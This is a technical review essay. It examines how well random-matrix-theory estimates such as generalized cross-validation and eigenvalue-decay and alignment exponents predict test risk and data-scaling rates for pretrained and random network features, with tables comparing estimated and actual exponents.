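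In *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) proved that GCV's estimate of the risk is wrong at almost every stopping time, even under ideal conditions, with independent Gaussian features and labels that are linear in those features. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, GCV moved far from the true risk as training went on, while leave-one-out cross-validation stayed accurate.

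This happens because the two methods fit the labels differently. Ridge regression with a small λ leaves about λ/λ̂ᵢ of the label unexplained along the direction of a sample eigenvalue λ̂ᵢ. As λ falls, these fractions all shrink in proportion. Gradient descent leaves about exp(−λ̂ᵢT) unexplained after a training time T, so the fraction for the smallest eigenvalue eventually becomes much larger than all the others. GCV divides an average of squares by the square of an average, and this ratio can grow to the order of N when one of N terms dominates.

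GCV can't simply be applied to networks trained in the usual way, even when a linear model approximates the network well. This doesn't affect Wei and colleagues' results, because they solved the ridge problem exactly.

### Few features

GCV can be accurate even when the data are low-dimensional. Suppose we fit ordinary least squares to 200 examples with 100 independent Gaussian features and labels that are pure noise. The average leverage is 1/2, so the training error is about half the noise variance and GCV multiplies it by 4. This gives a prediction of twice the noise variance, which is close to the actual error on new examples.

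GCV continued to perform well when Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with last-layer activations, where the number of training examples ranges from below the number of features to above it. Their treatment of noise as one more feature, however, does depend on high dimension. It works for any fixed positive λ, but it covers λ = 0 only if there are more features than examples and the data do not lie in a space of N or fewer dimensions.

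### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to minimize the risk that GCV predicts for their tangent kernels, then used those kernels for regression. They call GCV the kernel alignment risk estimator (KARE). On simulated data with 1,000 examples, the resulting kernel had a lower error in every experiment than both an ordinarily trained network and that network's tangent kernel. It also did better on handwritten digits and on data from particle physics, though the digits left little room for improvement.

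Minimizing an estimate is a hard test of it, because the optimizer may find parameters for which the estimate is low but the actual error is high. Evidently this did not happen badly enough to spoil the results. But the comparison used the final errors of different methods, so it is stronger evidence that GCV works as a training objective than that it predicts error accurately.

Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi (2026), in *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression*, applied random matrix theory to kernels computed by quantum circuits. Their formula for test risk agreed closely with simulations, even for circuits of only three and five qubits. However, the formula requires the population covariance, so the agreement is direct evidence for omniscient estimates but not for GCV.

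*Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) deals theoretically with labels that are not a linear function of the features, which matters because Wei and colleagues' bound for such systematic errors doesn't shrink with more data. None of these three works compared GCV with the actual risk on the features of a large pretrained network, so the 2022 experiments remain the most direct evidence for that case.

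### Why not use a test set?

A held-out test set can measure the error of any model, including a fine-tuned network, and it gives the percentage of misclassified images as easily as the squared error. The test images must be independent of the training set and come from the distribution of interest, but the method doesn't rely on a random matrix law.

If the squared errors of individual images have a standard deviation equal to their mean, about 330 test images are enough to estimate the risk to within 9% nine times out of ten, which is roughly the accuracy that GCV achieved. That is equal to less than 1% of the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

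GCV has a practical advantage over a held-out set when data are scarce. The version of Flowers-102 that Wei and colleagues used has only 2,040 images, so holding out 330 would remove a sixth of them. A model trained on the rest would also be worse than one trained on all the images. In the Gaussian example with λ close to zero, holding out a fifth of the examples raises the risk from 0.5‖β‖² to 0.6‖β‖², so five-fold cross-validation would overestimate the risk by 20%. But leave-one-out cross-validation also avoids this problem and, like GCV, needs only one fit for ridge regression.

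GCV therefore adds little to existing ways of measuring error. Wei and colleagues reply that measuring test error gives no explanation, but GCV's prediction is also just a number and gives none on its own. The explanation has to come from the omniscient risk estimate, which shows how the risk depends on the eigenvalues and the ground truth. GCV's accuracy matters mainly as evidence that the random matrix law behind both formulas holds for real features.

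## Can the theory predict the gain from pretraining and from more data?

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained features shrink more slowly than those of random features on all the datasets they compared. Pretrained features therefore vary along more directions (they have a higher effective dimension). This contradicts a common explanation of pretraining, that it compresses complicated images into a few useful dimensions. If it did, a few leading directions would account for more of the variation, and the eigenvalues would shrink faster. A theory based on the eigenvalues alone would predict that pretraining makes generalization worse.

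The omniscient risk estimate also depends on how the ground truth aligns with the eigenvectors. Wei and colleagues used this dependence to explain why pretraining helps and to estimate how fast the risk falls with more data.

### Eigenvalue decay and alignment

Suppose that the population eigenvalues and the squared true weights along their eigenvectors both follow power laws:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−1−γ)

(βᵀvᵢ)² ∝ i^(−δ)

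A larger γ means faster eigenvalue decay. A larger δ means better alignment, with more of the ground truth along the leading eigenvectors. Cui and colleagues showed in 2021 that, with noiseless labels and the best choice of λ, the omniscient estimate then falls as N^(−α), where

α = γ + δ

The contribution of direction i to the mean squared label is λᵢ(βᵀvᵢ)², which is proportional to i^(−1−γ−δ). A model trained on N examples can learn roughly N directions, so its risk is roughly the sum of the contributions from later directions. This sum is proportional to N^(−(γ+δ)).

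For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pretraining lowered the estimated γ from 0.535 to 0.270 and raised δ from −0.468 to −0.089. The actual α rose from 0.059 to 0.162. If the estimated power laws held exactly and there were infinitely many features, the directions beyond the 50,000th would contain 0.2% of the total mean square of the random features, compared with 5% for the pretrained ones. But they would account for 47% of the mean squared label with random features and 13% with pretrained features. Pretraining spreads the features over more directions while concentrating the labels on the leading ones.

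However, part of the rise in δ only offsets the fall in γ. If we stretched the features along their weaker eigenvectors, the eigenvalues would decay more slowly, and the true weights in those directions would have to shrink to produce the same labels. γ would fall, δ would rise by the same amount, and α would not change. The real gain is therefore the rise in δ minus the fall in γ. On CIFAR-10, δ rose by 0.379 and γ fell by 0.265, so the gain was 0.114. On Fashion-MNIST, δ rose by 0.313 and γ fell by 0.304, so the gain was only 0.009.

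The theory also explains the gain from pretraining only after the fact. Estimating δ requires the pretrained network and labelled examples of the new task, and we can't use the theory to predict which pretraining will produce good alignment. Wei and colleagues conclude that one can't judge features separately from the tasks they might be used for.

### Estimating the exponents from training data

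Cui and colleagues proposed estimating the decay from the sample eigenvalues, but these can be badly misleading. In the earlier Gaussian example, a curve fitted to the sample eigenvalues would show decay even though the population eigenvalues were all equal. Wei and colleagues found that the sample eigenvalues of CIFAR-100 features from a pretrained ResNet-34 converged slowly as N grew, and that the trend was not obvious from any single N. When they replaced the population covariance in the omniscient formula with the sample covariance of all 50,000 training images, the risk estimates were far off for small Nλ.

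They instead measure how certain totals change with N, and use the local Marchenko–Pastur law to relate these totals to the population.

For γ, the total is the trace of the inverse kernel matrix. At λ = 0, the law implies that tr(K⁻¹) ≈ 1/κ. With about N learnable directions, κ is close to the N-th population eigenvalue and therefore proportional to N^(−1−γ). It follows that

tr(K⁻¹)/N ∝ N^γ

One computes the left side for training sets of several sizes and plots its logarithm against log N. The slope is γ. If γ = 0.27, doubling the training set multiplies the left side by about 1.21.

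For δ, Wei and colleagues used the quantity with which they had tested the random matrix law, yᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹y. It is roughly the sum of the squared true weights over the directions whose eigenvalues exceed κ. There are about κ^(−1/(1+γ)) such directions, and the sum grows as their number to the power 1 − δ. Therefore

yᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹y ∝ κ^(−(1−δ)/(1+γ))

The sample eigenvalues give an estimate of κ, so one can measure this exponent, insert the estimate of γ and solve for δ. The procedure uses the training labels but no test set.

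### How close the estimates came

The table compares the estimates with the actual rate at which the risk fell. It also gives the rate at which GCV's predictions fell, where Wei and colleagues reported it.

| Dataset and network | γ | δ | Estimated α (γ + δ) | α from GCV | Actual α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 (random) | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 (pretrained) | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | – | 0.188 |
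| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (random) | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | – | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (pretrained) | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 (random) | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | – | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 (pretrained) | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 (pretrained) | 0.200 | −0.113 | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.099 |

Six of the seven estimates are too high, by 3% to 17%, and the one for Food-101 is 12% too low. (The preprint listed the actual α for Food-101 as 0.985 in one table and 0.099 in another. In the published version, Wei and colleagues give 0.099 in both, so 0.985 was a misprint.)

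The estimates rank all seven cases correctly, which neither exponent could do alone. The random network improves more slowly than the pretrained one on all three datasets with both networks, although γ alone would suggest the opposite. The three random networks have almost the same δ, but their actual α ranges from 0.014 to 0.166.

Some of the estimates look sensitive to small errors. For the random network on CIFAR-100, α = γ + δ is only 0.482 − 0.466 = 0.016. But an error in γ mostly cancels, because δ is calculated from the same γ. If the measured exponent of κ is −s, then δ = 1 − s(1 + γ), so α = (1 − s)(1 + γ). An error of 0.01 in γ changes α by less than 1%, while the same error in s would nearly double α or reduce it almost to zero.

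In the four cases with both figures, γ + δ is within 0.004 of the exponent from GCV. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates come from the same kernel matrices and labels, and under the random matrix law, the rate at which yᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹y changes with κ also determines the predicted risk. The two estimates err in the same direction on three of the four datasets, which suggests that most of the error comes from the small gap between GCV and the actual risk rather than from assuming power laws.

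The two rival measures did much worse. The spectrum-only estimate gave exponents of 0.008 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.134 for CIFAR-10, 0.070 for CIFAR-100 and 0.035 for Food-101, all too low. The norm-based measure again had the wrong sign. Wei and colleagues left Flowers-102 out of the scaling test because it is too small.

### From estimating to extrapolating

For the pretrained network on CIFAR-100, whose α is 0.124, ten times as much data cuts the risk by about 25%. Halving the risk takes about 270 times as much data, or over 13 million images instead of 50,000. For the random network, whose α is 0.014, ten times as much data cuts the risk by only 3%.

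An error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates. The largest relative error in the table is for the random network on Fashion-MNIST. For a tenfold increase in data, the estimated exponent implies a 36% fall in risk instead of 32%, so the predicted risk would be about 6% too low. It is much harder to predict how much data is needed to reach a given risk. For the pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the estimated exponent implies that halving the risk would take 46 times as much data, while the actual exponent implies 72 times.

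GCV estimates the risk at the present N and needs a training set of that size. Only the exponents apply to larger training sets, and they give the slope of the curve but not its height. One could combine the two by taking GCV's estimate at the largest available N and extending it with the estimated α. Wei and colleagues did not report testing this. They compared estimated exponents with actual ones on the same datasets, which shows that the theory describes the curve well but not that it can predict the risk at larger, unmeasured N. They could easily have set up such a test, for instance by estimating the exponents from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and predicting the risk with 50,000.

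The scaling test also used information a forecaster wouldn't have. For each N, Wei and colleagues chose the ridge strength λ with the lowest actual risk, then used GCV's prediction at that λ. This probably helped only a little, since GCV was accurate near the best λ and the λ that minimized its predicted risk would usually have been close to the one they chose.

Extrapolation also assumes that the power law continues. In the experiments, the curves became roughly straight on a logarithmic plot only once N was much larger than the number of classes, so the eventual slope couldn't be estimated from a few hundred images of Food-101. The rule α = γ + δ also assumes noiseless labels. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the squared error on new labels can't fall below σ², so the curve must eventually flatten. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so its curve might flatten only at large N, but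 an exponent fitted to the steep part wouldn't predict the flattening.

We also can't use the exponents to predict what a larger network would do. Each one is for a particular network on a particular dataset, and the network and dataset mostly change together in the table, so we can't separate the effect of network size from that of the task.

### Learning curves from pixel statistics

Wei and colleagues start from an already computed kernel matrix. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict the whole learning curve, the test risk at each N, without building a kernel matrix. They studied standard kernels that compare images directly, such as the Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two images.

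Karkada and colleagues start with the covariance of the pixels. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are the main patterns of variation in the images. They approximate the eigenvectors of the kernel's feature space by Hermite polynomials in these components, which are uncorrelated when the data are Gaussian. The eigenvalue of each polynomial is the product of the variances of the components in it, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For instance, if two components have variances of 0.5 and 0.2, the polynomial that multiplies them has an eigenvalue of 0.1 times the constant for degree 2. They proved this for Gaussian data in the limit of very wide kernels, where even distant images count as similar, but it is only an approximation for real images.

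The omniscient formula also needs the ground truth. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled images to measure how much of the target lies along each of 30,000 polynomials, correcting for the overlap between polynomials when the data aren't exactly Gaussian. They then put these measurements and the eigenvalues into the formula. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and telling even digits from odd ones in photographs of house numbers. They averaged the measured errors over up to 50 trials, each with a new test set of 5,000 images, and report that the predictions were accurate across several kernels and datasets.

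Wei, Hu and Steinhardt also tried predicting from eigenvalues computed directly, by diagonalizing a kernel matrix for 25,000 images. Those predictions got worse as the training set size approached 25,000. This is the slow convergence problem again, and calculating the eigenvalues from a formula avoids it.

The same measurement of the target can be used for many kernels, which improves on computing GCV separately for each one, but it still requires data. Karkada and colleagues point out that recovering the target completely from N samples would be as hard as the original learning problem. They aim only for a decomposition good enough to predict regression with up to N examples, so the number of labelled images still limits the training set sizes they can predict for.

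The approximation also breaks down for narrow kernels, and for less smooth kernels it needs data with an effective dimension of about 20 or more. To reach this, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances of the principal components in some experiments and rescaled the images to equal length. Agreement was worse on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, and worse still on a table of mushroom characteristics, whose principal components are far from Gaussian. The method also requires a kernel whose value doesn't change when both inputs are rotated the same way in pixel space. A ResNet's kernel doesn't meet this requirement because the network treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, so the method can't replace the measurements on pretrained features.

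Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, asked where a kernel's eigenvalue decay comes from. They assumed Gaussian inputs whose j-th component has variance proportional to j^(−a). For kernels that are polynomials in the dot product of two inputs, they proved that if a is above 1, the eigenvalues decay at the same rate as these variances, so γ = a − 1 in the notation used here.

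If a is below 1, the effective dimension of the data becomes important. One measure of it is the total variance divided by the largest variance. For 10,000 components, this is 10,000 if their variances are equal, but about 200 if a = 1/2. Wortsman and Loureiro proved, for one family of kernels, that the number of examples needed depends on the effective dimension. This helps to explain why kernels can learn from images with thousands of pixels. But the theorem is about Gaussian inputs and doesn't give the exponents of a pretrained network.

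### Networks that learn their features

All these predictions treat the features as fixed, but features change in ordinary training. The exponents γ and δ can change with them, so values measured at the start may not describe the finished network. Wei and colleagues suggest that future work track the eNTK's eigenvalue decay and alignment during training to learn how features develop.

Some theorists have begun to apply random matrix theory to features that change during training. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) analysed fully connected two-layer networks after a single large step of gradient descent, far less training than a pretrained ResNet receives. Wortsman and Loureiro cite several derivations of scaling laws for two-layer networks that learn from a "teacher" network. The inputs in those derivations are Gaussian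 with equal variance in every direction, unlike real images.

Karkada and colleagues trained somewhat larger networks, with three layers and set up so that their features would change, to reproduce one Hermite polynomial at a time on Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m. The time each network took to bring its squared error down to 0.1 was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the polynomial's eigenvalue in their kernel theory, so a polynomial with a quarter of the eigenvalue took about twice as long. The kernel's eigenvalues therefore predicted which functions these networks would learn faster, even though the networks no longer behaved like fixed kernels. However, the experiment measured training time on simple artificial targets, not how test error falls with more data.

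None of these works predicts the error of a language model. The power laws that Kaplan and colleagues reported for language models in 2020 relate performance to model size, compute and the amount of data, whereas α describes only the effect of more data on a fixed set of features.
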